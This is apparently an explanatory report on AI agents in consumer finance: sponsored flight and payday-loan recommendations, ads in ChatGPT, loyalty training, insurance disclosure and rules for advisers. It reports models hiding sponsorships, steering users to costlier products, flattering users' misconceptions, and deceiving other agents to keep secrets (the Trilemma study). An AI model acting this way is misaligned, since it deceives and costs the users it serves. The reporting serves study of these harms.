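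The models also sometimes recommended the more expensive ticket to users who couldn't afford it. On average, they did so 21.4% of the time when the user could afford only the cheaper ticket and 31.5% of the time when the user could afford neither.

In another experiment, the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. The researchers detected no false statements about price, duration or stopovers, but the models did filter information selectively. When they mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and left out the price 21% of the time.

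In the last experiment, a user in serious financial trouble wanted advice. The system prompt encouraged the model to promote well-known payday lenders when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Payday lenders make short-term loans at very high cost. Nine of the ten models tested recommended the lenders more than 60% of the time.

| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship when mentioning a sponsored flight | Recommended a payday lender |
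|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | Over 60% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 61–76% | Over 60%, and 100% without reasoning |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% | Over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% | 0–1% |

The ranges cover different users and reasoning levels. Claude 4.5 Opus did best in the first and last columns and worst in the middle one, so a single loyalty score would have hidden a serious fault. Capability also didn't reliably predict how well a model treated users. Larger Claude and Gemini models treated users much better than smaller ones did, and larger GPT models slightly better, but larger Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models treated them worse.

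Wu and colleagues also told the models to act only in the customer's interests. Many then recommended the sponsored flight less often, though their rates often stayed well above zero. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. A deployer could truthfully publish this instruction while its agent still recommended the more expensive flight to users.

The study measured benefit only by price, though a traveller might pay more for a better departure time. Its users were simulated, so the results don't show whether people would follow the advice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) did find that such advice can sway real users. The models are also out of date. Only two of the 23 were still available when Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated the flight test for *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), so the percentages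 are poor estimates of what a current agent would do. The more lasting findings are probably that a mild hint from a deployer can shift recommendations and that models differ enormously in how they respond to it.

### Favouritism that nobody paid for

An agent can favour a seller even when no one has paid it to do so. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) gave three models lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented brands. All ten had the same price, rating, number of reviews and description, so a model with no brand preference would have picked the real brand about 10% of the time. The models picked it every time, in two languages and four product categories.

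A person might reasonably prefer an established brand because it has a reputation to lose. But an agent that applied this preference to savings accounts would never mention a new bank with identical terms. If the agent still favored the established bank when the new one paid more, savers would lose money.

Zac and Gal found something similar with real buyers. They gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep the change. Some used ordinary search, some used ChatGPT or Gemini, and some used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products. People who used the chatbots spent more than those who used search, even when nobody had told the chatbot to upsell. The increase was largest, at over a euro, with the version that had been told to. Part of the explanation is that the chatbots directed people to top brands, whereas Amazon's search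 tends to favour best-sellers. The products that chatbot users bought had no better Amazon ratings, although ratings are a crude measure of quality.

Models also favour their makers' products. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank AI providers for tasks such as coding and mathematics, then compared the rankings with benchmark performance. Models from all three companies ranked their own company's products about 0.2 positions too high, and OpenAI's were the most self-promoting. This bias is small, equivalent to moving up one place in every five rankings, and benchmarks are an imperfect standard of merit. It would matter more if a bank's agent were similarly biased towards the bank's own accounts. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related bias, directly relevant to investment, in which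 models repeatedly rank AI first when asked for recommendations in several domains.

The way options are presented can also affect an agent's choice. *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) found that models' rankings were extremely sensitive to the order of the items they received. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah, Omar Besbes and colleagues tested shopping agents in a mock online shop. Every model favoured the top row of products, but different models favoured different columns. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), a popularity claim such as "Sold 50k+ units" lowered accuracy by 18.5% to 24.5%, depending on the model.

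These habits are failures of competence, since no one set out to take advantage of the user. But a seller who learns of these habits can exploit them. If an agent favours the first lender in a feed, whoever controls the feed can sell the top position, possibly without the deployer's knowledge. A loyal deployer would have to look for such biases and correct them.

### Who pays for the assistant

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2024 that he thought of advertising as "a last resort". According to Hindustan Times' *Last resort to reality*, the company announced in January 2026 that it would show ads on ChatGPT's free plan and its low-priced Go plan, but not on more expensive plans. Tests began in the United States in February. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had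 run campaigns. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) puts ad revenue at an annual rate of $1bn at the end of August.

OpenAI has loosened its rules on ads in health and finance conversations. In its launch announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promised that ads would not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April the company added that it no longer blocked ads by default in medical, legal and financial advice contexts, according to Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*. An OpenAI spokesperson told the magazine that such ads would appear only in limited circumstances. Her examples included ads alongside general questions about diet and ads for budgeting tools in response to broad financial questions.

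Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* describes an August 2026 policy under which OpenAI approves finance and health care advertisers one at a time. Eligible health categories include health insurance, supplements, medical testing and hospitals. The policy still bars ads from conversations about personal or mental health.

That boundary will be hard to draw. Someone who asks for the cheapest health insurance for a person with diabetes is both shopping and disclosing an illness. Search Engine Journal cites a test by SE Ranking, a company that sells ad tracking, in which ads appeared on 28.69% of commercial health-care prompts in ChatGPT. SE Ranking recorded 2.64% in Google's AI Mode, using different queries. The prompts were commercial, so neither figure shows that ads appeared in the conversations OpenAI means to protect.

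OpenAI also says that ads never influence ChatGPT's answers and are always separate and labelled. EconoTimes describes a design in which one system writes the reply and another chooses the ad. If this separation holds, ChatGPT's setup differs greatly from the one Wu and colleagues tested, where the model that gave the advice also knew about the sponsors. Users can't verify the separation, and Hindustan Times noted in January that nobody had done so independently.

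Separation doesn't remove every conflict. A company that sells ads gains when conversations turn to buying, and it could train its model to encourage this without naming any sponsor. AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* quotes a former OpenAI researcher who resigned after the launch and warned that what people disclose to chatbots could be used to manipulate them in ways nobody yet has the tools to understand or prevent. A paid subscription removes the ads, but the people who can't afford one are often those a bad loan would hurt most.

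Commissions create a more direct conflict of interest. A broker or comparison site may earn money each time the agent on its website sends someone to a lender, so it has a motive to write the kind of prompt that Wu and colleagues tested. A ban on commissions, like the UK's ban for investment advice, removes the payment.

### Can training make an agent loyal?

*Loyal Agents*, a September 2026 paper on selective disclosure, treats loyalty as something a model can learn. It defines a loyal agent as one that keeps private information from outsiders who could use it against the user, and that bases its decisions on evidence the user has authorised rather than on outsiders' manipulation. The paper introduces a benchmark to measure both behaviours, with 10,298 synthetic cases in 42 scenarios, including rent negotiations, insurance claims and the choice of a fund or credit card.

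In the privacy cases, the model drafts eight replies on a person's behalf, for example from a tenant to her landlord. A second model, playing the landlord, reads each reply without seeing the tenant's file and tries to work out her secrets. A third model scores each reply's usefulness, U, from 0 to 1, and its leakage, L, the share of the secrets the landlord recovered, weighted by how damaging they are. The reward is U − 0.5L, and training makes the model more likely to produce replies whose reward is above the average of the eight.

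Suppose the tenant has three secrets: her maximum rent (weight 3), her moving deadline (weight 2) and an earlier rejection (weight 1). If a fully useful reply reveals only the deadline, L is 2/6 and the reward is about 0.83. An agent that said nothing would leak nothing, but it would earn no reward because it would not have helped her.

In the manipulation cases, the model chooses among three options after reading material that includes planted pressure, such as fake endorsements, sponsored rankings and false urgency. It scores between 0.5 and 1 for choosing the option that the clean evidence supports, depending on how well that evidence backs its stated reasons. A wrong choice scores at most −0.5.

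| Model | Leakage before training | Leakage after | Right choices before training | Right choices after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58% | 19% | 54% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 6% | 59% | 71% |
| Marin-8B | 57% | 13% | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | not trained | 88% | not trained |
| GPT-5.5 | 19% | not trained | 84% | not trained |

These are large gains for small models, and they didn't come from making more false or misleading statements. Such statements appeared in at most 3.1% of sampled replies, at similar rates before and after training. The trained Qwen model also did better on a benchmark built by other researchers. Training the same model only on mathematics problems improved its mathematics but made it worse on both halves of loyalty, which is further evidence that competence and loyalty are separate.

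Without this training, the larger commercial models resisted manipulation better, but they still chose wrongly in about one case in seven. The test cases also came from the same 42 scenarios as the training cases, so the results are weak evidence of how the agents would handle an unfamiliar kind of manipulation.

A bigger gap is that the adversary in *Loyal Agents* is always an outsider. The training assumes that the agent's instructions serve the user, so it doesn't cover the conflict in the flight-booking study, where the pressure came from the deployer. The training might help an honest deployer's agent resist a lender's sales talk, but a deployer that earns commissions would have little reason to train an agent to resist the deployer's prompt.

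### The illness on the insurance form

An agent's loyalty to its user has limits even when the deployer is honest. Suppose a man asks his agent to apply for life insurance. The agent has read messages showing that he has heart disease, and the form includes a question about it. If he answers truthfully, he will pay £300 more a year. The UK's Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012 requires him to take reasonable care not to misrepresent the facts. If he deliberately gives a false answer that affects the insurer's decision, the insurer can cancel the policy and refuse every claim.

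In many such cases a loyal agent would favour honesty simply because the expected loss from lying is greater than the saving. The lie saves him £300 a year, or £3,000 over ten years. But if there is a one in twenty chance that his family will claim £150,000 and the insurer will discover the lie and refuse to pay, the expected loss is £7,500.

The case becomes hard if the insurer would never find out, because the lie then benefits him at the expense of the insurer and its other customers. The scoring rule in *Loyal Agents* treats the insurer as a counterparty, so the illness looks like a secret that a loyal agent should protect. *Loyal Agents* avoids this result by stipulating that legal duties to disclose override the user's interest in secrecy, and it leaves cases involving those duties out of the benchmark. Its results therefore don't show what a trained agent would write on the form. *Loyal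 Agents* acknowledges that compulsory disclosure needs a separate test, and suggests that deployers could enforce such disclosure through software outside the model.

There is some reason to worry about what an agent would do without such a safeguard. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated a workplace in which agents allocated tasks for four employees. Two of the employees had privately said that they wouldn't work with a colleague who had harassed them. Their agents had been told to keep private matters confidential, though nobody had told them to lie, and other agents pressed them to explain their preferences.

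Of the 135 agents based on open-weight models that tried to avoid the colleague, 41 made false claims and another 66 misled the others with true statements, by presenting a real consideration as if it were their reason. Stronger confidentiality instructions cut the share of agents that revealed the secret from 71% to 1%, but deception became more common than with no such instruction. In a further test, adding an instruction never to lie did not reduce deception.

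This was one scenario, and Taraz and colleagues don't claim the rates would carry over to others. Agents might do better on an insurance form, because the legal duty is plain, or worse, because a yes-or-no question leaves no room for a tactful refusal. An agent with strict orders to protect its user's medical history might tick "no" even though the user never asked it to.

Under the law, a human adviser's duty of loyalty doesn't extend to helping with fraud. A broker who knows about the heart disease may not submit a form that denies it. That doesn't mean the agent should disclose the illness against the man's wishes, which would betray him in a different way. The agent can stop before submitting anything, explain what a false answer could cost his family, and look for insurers that charge less for his condition. The man can still decide not to apply.

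He could also fill in the form himself and lie, and the agent would not have prevented the fraud. That is tolerable, because the agent's job is to act for him within the law, not to police him. The greater risk is that an agent working unattended will decide how to answer a health question before he knows there is a decision to make. Its deployer can prevent this by requiring it to send him every health question in the insurer's own words, with a warning about false answers, and wait for his reply.

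## Financial advice and delegated transactions

Suppose a woman asks an agent where to invest $50,000 until she retires in 25 years. The agent recommends a fund that holds shares in several hundred large companies. It describes those holdings correctly but leaves out the annual fee, which is 1.2% of her balance. Another fund holds nearly the same shares but charges 0.2%.

If both funds earn 6% a year before fees and the annual fee is f, her balance after 25 years is $50,000 × (1.06 − f)²⁵.

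| Annual fee | Balance after 25 years | Cost of the fee |
|---|---|---|
| None | $214,600 | – |
| 0.2% | $204,700 | $9,900 |
| 1.2% | $161,400 | $53,200 |

The omission costs her about $43,000, a fifth of what she could have had. The difference is only about $500 in the first year, but it keeps widening because money paid in fees can no longer grow.

She is unlikely to discover this from the funds' returns. Suppose the two funds have different holdings, and the gap between their yearly returns has a standard deviation of five percentage points. After n years, the average gap has a standard error of 5/√n points, so she would need about 100 years of returns before a one-point difference in fees was twice the standard error. She could have read the fee in a minute, but only if she had known to look for it and compare it with another fund's.

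Similarly, an agent may leave out the savings account with the best rate if the bank has no agreement with the agent's deployer. A commission can also raise the price of a loan as well as its rank. Many British car dealers used to arrange loans under contracts that let them set the buyer's interest rate and paid them more for setting it higher. The FCA estimated in 2019 that this could add about £1,100 in interest to a typical four-year loan of £10,000, and it banned these contracts from January 2021. Buyers had seen the interest rate they were charged, but not the lower rate the dealer could have offered.

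### How human advisers treat the same client

An agent's advice should be compared with the advice people get now, which is often poor. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar tested that advice by sending undercover shoppers to financial advisers around Boston. In more than 250 visits, the shoppers asked how to invest their retirement savings. In half of the visits, they favored a common mistake, such as buying whatever had recently gone up or keeping their savings in their employer's stock. Other shoppers already held a diversified mix of low-fee index funds, which track a market and which finance researchers generally recommend for ordinary investors.

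An adviser can sell new funds to a client who chases past returns, but he earns little from one who is content with index funds. The advisers failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced those that served the advisers' own interests. They also pushed actively managed funds, which charge more because managers pick the investments, even on clients who already had a good portfolio.

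In a statement to a forum on middle-class economics, Schoar (2015) reported that advisers encouraged index funds in 7.5% of the visits and strongly pushed active funds in half. When advisers mentioned fees, they usually played them down. Advisers who owed clients a fiduciary duty gave better and less biased advice than those who were only brokers, though the people who choose each job may differ in other ways.

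ideas42's *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018) puts the cost of such conflicts at $17bn a year for Americans, with returns about 1% lower for each affected investor. The same figures appear in a 2015 report by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, which applied a loss of one percentage point to about $1.7 trillion of retirement savings. That makes $17bn a rough estimate, but one point a year is also the gap between the two funds in the example above.

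Conflicts of interest don't explain all of this bad advice. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero found in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (2021) that Canadian advisers also chased returns and bought expensive active funds in their own accounts, so many of them apparently believed what they told their clients. An agent that learned about investing from such advisers' writing could repeat their mistakes even if it had no conflict of interest.

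### Disclosing commissions or banning them

The economists Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani modelled how commissions distort advice in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2012). In a simplified version, an adviser can recommend product A or product B, which pay her commissions of a and b. She privately estimates the probability q that A suits the customer better. If she recommends the wrong product, she bears a cost w, which covers legal liability, lost reputation and her own conscience. She recommends A when

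a − (1 − q)w ≥ b − qw, which rearranges to q ≥ ½ − (a − b)/2w.

If the commissions are equal, she recommends whichever product is more likely to suit the customer. If A pays $100 more and w is $400, the threshold falls to 0.375, so she may recommend A even when B has a 62% chance of being better. Raising w to $2,000 brings the threshold up to 0.475. A regulator can therefore improve advice by removing the difference in commissions or by making bad recommendations costlier for the adviser. An AI agent has no conscience to rely on, so its deployer's w depends almost entirely on whether anyone catches the bad recommendations.

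In Inderst and Ottaviani's analysis, commissions are not always harmful. A supplier with lower costs can afford to pay a higher commission, so the bias sometimes favours the more efficient product. Their companion paper, *How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (2012), adds that commissions can reward an adviser for learning which product suits a customer. The effect of commissions depends heavily on whether customers recognise the bias. Wary customers discount the advice and won't overpay for it, but naive ones pay full price for advice they wrongly think is impartial. Disclosure should help naive customers by making them wary.

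Requiring advisers and brokers to disclose how they are paid has often had disappointing results. Germany required advisers to explain at the start of a session how they earn their money, but Schoar said this had no noticeable effect because it is too easy to overwhelm a customer with information. In 2004, James Lacko and Janis Pappalardo of the US Federal Trade Commission tested a proposed disclosure of mortgage brokers' pay on more than 500 recent borrowers. The disclosure made borrowers worse at identifying the cheaper loan. It also put them off brokers' loans that cost no more than the alternatives, because direct lenders had no such payment to disclose.

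Since the end of 2012, the UK has banned investment advisers from taking commission from the companies whose products they recommend. Advisers must instead charge clients a fee for new advice. A 2014 review for the FCA by the consultancy Europe Economics found that sales had shifted away from products that used to pay high commissions and towards those that had paid little or nothing. The ban seems to have worked as intended for people who still received advice.

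The ban's effect on access to advice is less clear. The *Financial Advice Market Review*, which the Treasury and the FCA published in 2016, reported that the share of advice firms requiring a portfolio of more than £100,000 rose from about 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015. Smaller savers therefore had fewer firms to choose from. But the reform also raised the qualifications that advisers needed, and several large banks cut back their advice services around the same time after mis-selling scandals, so it is hard to say how much of the change the ban caused. Some of the savers who lost their adviser had also been paying for poor advice through commissions they hardly noticed.

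Access is less of a concern with AI agents, because software can advise a saver with £5,000 for almost nothing. But someone must still pay for the agent, and a ban on commissions does not stop a company from recommending its own products. A bank whose agent recommends the bank's own fund, for example, keeps the whole fee without taking a commission. Schoar feared that the UK's ban would favour advisers who belong to one fund company over independent ones.

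Robo-advisers build and manage a portfolio from a customer's answers to a questionnaire. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), many of them already earn revenue from affiliated funds and from sweeping customers' idle cash into accounts that pay below-market interest. In 2022, three Charles Schwab subsidiaries paid $187m to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), without admitting or denying them. Schwab had advertised a robo-adviser with no advisory fee, but kept part of each portfolio in cash at its own bank, which lent the money out at a profit. The SEC alleged that Schwab's own analysis showed that the cash would lower customers' returns in most market conditions, and that Schwab had not told them.

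### What language models recommend

*Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 16,200 prompts about stocks, mutual funds, cryptocurrencies, savings accounts and mixed portfolios. It used the Gini index to measure how concentrated the recommendations were. The index is 0 if a model recommends every product it names equally often, and approaches 1 if one product gets nearly all the recommendations. The average was above 0.9 for each of the four categories other than mixed portfolios. The models consistently favoured Apple and Microsoft, and prompts designed to reduce the bias did not remove it.

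High concentration isn't necessarily bad advice. If one cheap index fund suits most savers, a good adviser will recommend it most of the time, and the funds the models named most often included some from Vanguard, which is known for low fees. It is more troubling that the selection of funds depended so much on the model. Gemini 1.5 Flash named only 12 mutual funds across all its answers, compared with an average of 47 for the seven models. Newer models have since replaced all seven, so the most frequently named funds may have changed.

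An agent can also base its advice on some facts about its user and largely ignore others. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) asked GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4 to build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients from 20 products. Because age, income, savings and other traits varied independently, Ross and Lo could use simple statistical models to find which facts predicted the portfolios. In most of these statistical models, the client's self-reported appetite for risk accounted for between 57% and 88% of the predictive weight, and income accounted for very little.

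The researchers measured this reliance by squaring each fact's share of the weight and adding the squares, so a model that used only one fact would score 1. GPT-4o scored 0.78 when deciding how much to put in shares. The largest GPT-5.4 model weighted the facts more evenly. Searching the web made all four models' portfolios more diversified, but it also made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more similar across clients.

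Ross and Lo accept that no portfolio is uniquely correct, so they tested what changed the advice instead of marking it right or wrong. Their results still raise the concern that a 63-year-old who calls herself adventurous but needs her money in two years could get much the same portfolio as an adventurous 30-year-old. She would have no way to tell, because she would see only her own portfolio.

Neither test varied the products' fees or gave the deployer a commission. The best evidence on commissions is still Wu and colleagues' work on sponsored flights and payday loans, so nobody has yet shown how often a current agent would leave out the 1.2%.

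### Better advice or more agreeable advice?

Users could discipline bad agents if they preferred agents that advised them well. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026), a study from September, suggests that people respond strongly to the manner of financial advice. The researchers gave 285 American adults advice on decisions such as credit card debt, travel insurance and long-term investing. ChatGPT wrote the original advice, and the researchers rewrote it in two versions, one in the measured tone of a financial planner and another in the chatty tone of an online forum. They kept the main facts, the reasoning and the recommendation the same. Some participants saw a true label for the source, some saw a false label and some saw none.

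Participants rated the planner's style about a third of a standard deviation higher than the AI's for clarity, reasoning and relevance, and they worried less that it would mislead or harm someone. When they ranked all three versions side by side, 47% put the planner's first, 29% the forum's and 24% the AI's. The planner's style did equally well without a label. Participants also thought the source was more knowledgeable when a label named an expert, and this effect did not differ detectably between styles.

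A deployer could copy the planner's tone with one line in a prompt, without adding expertise. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) reports a similar preference, with expert-style advice ahead of AI-style advice on nine of ten measures. Neither result shows that people prefer worse advice, though, because the recommendation stayed the same.

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment that did let the quality vary. Participants played investors with particular preferences. They told a chatbot what they wanted, discussed four stocks with it and ranked the stocks. The researchers then measured how closely each ranking matched an expert's, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

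| Adviser | Match with the expert's ranking | Willingness to use it (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonal | 0.11 | 5.3 |
| Personalised | 0.31 | 5.5 |
| Personalised, conscientious manner | 0.26 | 4.9 |
| Personalised, extroverted manner | 0.12 | 5.5 |

About 30 people compared the first two advisers, and another 30 or so compared the last two. The second group was significantly more willing to use the extroverted adviser, although it gave them worse guidance. With so few people, the difference in quality could be chance, and the model, Llama 3.1 8B, is weak by current standards. The first group's answers are also worrying, because people trusted the personalised adviser no more than the impersonal one, although it helped them more. When the personalised adviser misunderstood what the investor wanted, the match with the expert fell to −0.23, so confident personal advice could be worse than generic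 advice.

Agreeable advice can also entrench a costly belief. Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, asked people to rate ten common financial misconceptions from −100 to 100, then focused on the one each person held most strongly. In an experiment with 721 participants, some talked to a version of GPT-4o instructed to correct the belief. Their agreement with the belief fell by 49 points more than that of a control group who did an unrelated task. Others talked to a version instructed only to discuss the belief. Their agreement hardly changed on average, but 27.6% of them became noticeably more convinced, compared with 10.8% of the control group.

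GPT-4o gave inconsistent answers when the researchers asked it repeatedly about the same misconceptions, so it may have endorsed some of them in conversation. Zaino reports in *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* that Eric So, one of the researchers, also blames chatbots' habit of telling users what they want to hear. The size of the correction may be somewhat inflated because the researchers excluded 24% of the people whose chatbot tried to correct them, partly for saying too little that was relevant, and at most 5% of each other group. They also measured people's beliefs rather than their investments.

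Even so, the experiment shows that people don't simply want agreement, because they will change their minds when an adviser contradicts them. In a separate experiment, the change was still there ten days later. But the adviser has to seem competent. When the chatbot pitched its arguments well below a participant's financial knowledge, it shifted the participant's belief by 29 points less than when it matched that knowledge. On the available evidence, users reward a confident, friendly manner much more reliably than they reward good advice, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of an agent's quality.

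People may also tell an agent things they would hide from a human. Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes experiments by So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang. In one, 965 people imagined a problem such as a large credit card debt. Most preferred to explain it to a human adviser if the cause was medical bills, but to an AI if it was frivolous spending. In another experiment, participants described an embarrassing problem of their own and were paid more for disclosing more. They justified their behaviour 33% of the time to a human and 15% of the time to an AI.

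An agent can give better advice about a debt if users tell it the real cause. But a deployer that earns commission on loans could also use what they confess to find borrowers who are too ashamed to ask anyone else for help.

### When the agent moves the money

An agent with authority to trade can cost its user money even if each transaction looks reasonable. Brokers who earn a commission on every trade have long had a motive to trade too often, a practice regulators call churning. If an agent switched the $50,000 between funds ten times a year at a cost of 0.1% each time, the investor would lose about as much as she would to the more expensive fund, even though her log would list each small charge accurately.

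A customer will find it even harder to judge whether she got a good price on a trade. Robinhood, an American broker, offered trades without commission and earned much of its revenue from trading firms that paid to handle its customers' orders. In 2020 the SEC charged it with failing to properly disclose these payments and with obtaining poor prices for customers. Robinhood paid $65m to settle the charges without admitting or denying them. The SEC calculated that the poor prices had cost customers $34.1m more than they saved on commissions.

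Delegation could still help savers a great deal. Mills suggests that if enough people let agents manage their money, the agents might continuously move it to wherever each customer gets the best deal, which could in theory change the pricing of savings and insurance. Banks would find it harder to profit from customers who never switch. But savers would gain only if their agents could see the best accounts and had instructions to choose them.

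Mills thinks control of the AI layer, the software between customers and financial firms, may become a major source of market power. A customer who once visited her bank's website will ask an agent to search, compare and buy for her. The agent's owner can then influence which products she sees, how they rank and who earns money from the sale. Even a bank with the best account on the market will need the agent to mention it, because the bank no longer deals with her directly. Mills says the owner could be the maker of a phone's operating system, a general-purpose AI company or a comparison site, and that customers might also have agents of their own.

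Competition can weaken this power only if customers notice what an agent left out, and they rarely can. Customers who do distrust an agent can try another, and Mills himself expects AI to make it easier for new financial firms to enter the market. The models' lists of funds also differ so much that a fund company's sales may depend on which model its customers use.

Mills recommends that the FCA develop a public-interest AI service to improve people's financial capability. Such a service could give users an independent second opinion, uninfluenced by commissions. It would still have to choose which products to mention, so someone would need to check its selection rule too.

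### The rules for American advisers

In the United States, an adviser's duty depends on their legal category. Investment advisers registered under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 owe their clients a fiduciary duty. Brokers fall under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, in force since June 2020. When they recommend a security to a retail customer, they must act in the customer's best interest and not put their own interests ahead of the customer's. They must understand the costs of what they recommend, so a broker who ignored the 1.2% fee could be in breach, but they need not recommend the cheapest product. A broker may also offer a limited range of products, such as its own firm's funds, if it discloses the limit and the recommendation still meets the standard.

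Regulation Best Interest requires firms to mitigate conflicts that give "a natural person" who works for them an incentive to favour the firm. This requirement fits AI agents awkwardly, because an agent is not a natural person and earns no bonus. The rule still covers the firm's own conflicts, but for many of those the minimum requirement is disclosure.

In 2023 the SEC proposed a stricter rule on predictive data analytics. If a firm's technology put the firm's interests ahead of investors', disclosing the conflict would not have been enough, and the firm would have had to eliminate it or neutralise its effect. Firms objected that the rule defined the technology broadly enough to include ordinary spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, which left the older duties in force, as *Agentic AI* notes.

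The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body that oversees American brokers, has issued guidance on agents but no special rules. It told firms in 2024 that its existing rules apply whether or not they use AI. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority a user meant to give them or take steps that are hard to reconstruct. It adds that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors. FINRA suggests that firms track what their agents do, restrict what they can do and decide where a human must step in.

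These duties apply to brokers and registered advisers, and it is unsettled whether a company that offers a general-purpose agent is either. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the publisher of an impersonal investment newsletter did not have to register as an adviser. An agent that recommends a fund after reading a user's bank statements is giving personalized advice, so the company that offers it probably has a much weaker case for the same treatment.

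Securities rules don't cover ordinary loans or savings accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau addressed that gap in February 2024, when it warned in a circular that the operator of a comparison tool could break the federal ban on abusive practices by steering people towards the financial products that paid it most. The Bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025 along with dozens of other guidance documents, but the ban is still law.

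## Insurance: choosing cover and deciding claims

Customers and insurers can both use AI systems. An agent may choose a policy for a customer, and years later her insurer may use its own system to help decide whether to pay her claim.

### Why the cheapest policy can cost more

Suppose a woman asks an agent for the cheapest home insurance. The agent finds policy A at £240 a year and policy B at £310, and recommends A. Both premiums are correct, but A has a higher excess (or deductible, in the US), which is the part of any claim that the customer pays herself. A also excludes the cost of finding a hidden leak. That winter a pipe leaks under her kitchen floor. A plumber charges £800 to find the leak, and the water does £2,400 of damage.

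| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Annual premium | £240 | £310 |
| Excess | £500 | £150 |
| Cost of finding the leak | Excluded | Covered |
| What she pays in a year without a leak | £240 | £310 |
| What she pays in a year with the leak | £1,540 | £460 |

Policy A costs her £70 less in a year without such a leak and £1,080 more in a year with one. It would still be cheaper on average if her chance of a leak were below about 6% a year (70/1,150), so the agent's choice isn't necessarily wrong. But people buy insurance for the years when something goes wrong, and she can't weigh that risk if she sees only the two premiums.

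The insurer's claims record may matter even more. If A's insurer refused the whole claim, she would be £3,440 out of pocket. An agent could take into account the FCA's published figures on how often British insurers accept claims and how much they pay on average. These figures are only a rough guide, since an insurer may refuse more claims because its customers make more invalid ones.

The agent would choose better if it estimated her total cost over several plausible years, using what it knows about her house and savings. Mills thinks personalisation could match people to more suitable products, but he warns that it could also make prices opaque and help firms manipulate customers. He also reports that just 30% of people in the UK hold life or income protection insurance. An agent that only compares premiums won't tell people when they lack cover they need. If its deployer earns a commission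 on each sale, though, an agent might tell every customer that they need more cover, including those who don't.

### Comparison sites and brokers

Price-comparison websites had these problems long before AI agents did. They typically rank policies by premium and earn a commission from the insurer when a customer buys. In a 2014 review, the FCA found that the sites' focus on headline price and brand could distract customers from what the policies covered. Some sites also failed to disclose a possible conflict of interest when they belonged to the same group as an insurer or broker.

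Ranking by premium can also make the policies worse. An insurer that raises its excess from £150 to £500 can charge less and move up the list, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. If millions of agents ranked policies this way, insurers would have a stronger reason to remove cover that customers won't miss until they claim.

Insurance brokers are supposed to look beyond the premium, but some have had a financial reason to favour particular insurers. In October 2004 Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, sued Marsh & McLennan, then the world's largest insurance broker. Businesses hired Marsh to find them cover, but insurers also paid it contingent commissions, which depended on how much business it sent them or how profitable that business was. Spitzer alleged that Marsh steered clients towards the insurers that paid it most, and that it asked other insurers for artificially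 high bids to make the favoured insurer's bid look competitive.

Marsh settled in January 2005 and agreed to pay clients $850m, without admitting or denying the allegations. Three other large brokers, Aon, Willis and Arthur J. Gallagher, reached smaller settlements with regulators over the next few months.

The alleged fake bids are a close precedent for selective filtering. A client who checked the three quotes would have found that the insurers had really quoted those prices, but two of the quotes existed only to make the third look good. An agent could achieve much the same effect without collusion, by showing the policy its deployer favours next to two poor ones.

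Contingent commissions are also harder to spot than ordinary ones. A broker could truthfully tell a client that it earned 10% whichever insurer she chose, and still be a few sales short of a year-end bonus from one of them. Marsh, Aon and Willis gave up contingent commissions when they settled, but in 2010 regulators let the brokers accept them again if they told clients. A customer whose agent reports only the commission on her own policy could be unaware of the payment that influenced its choice.

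People can already shop for insurance inside an AI assistant. In February 2026, the American comparison site Insurify launched a ChatGPT app that compares car insurance. The app can compare only insurers that Insurify can get quotes from.

### When the system works for the insurer

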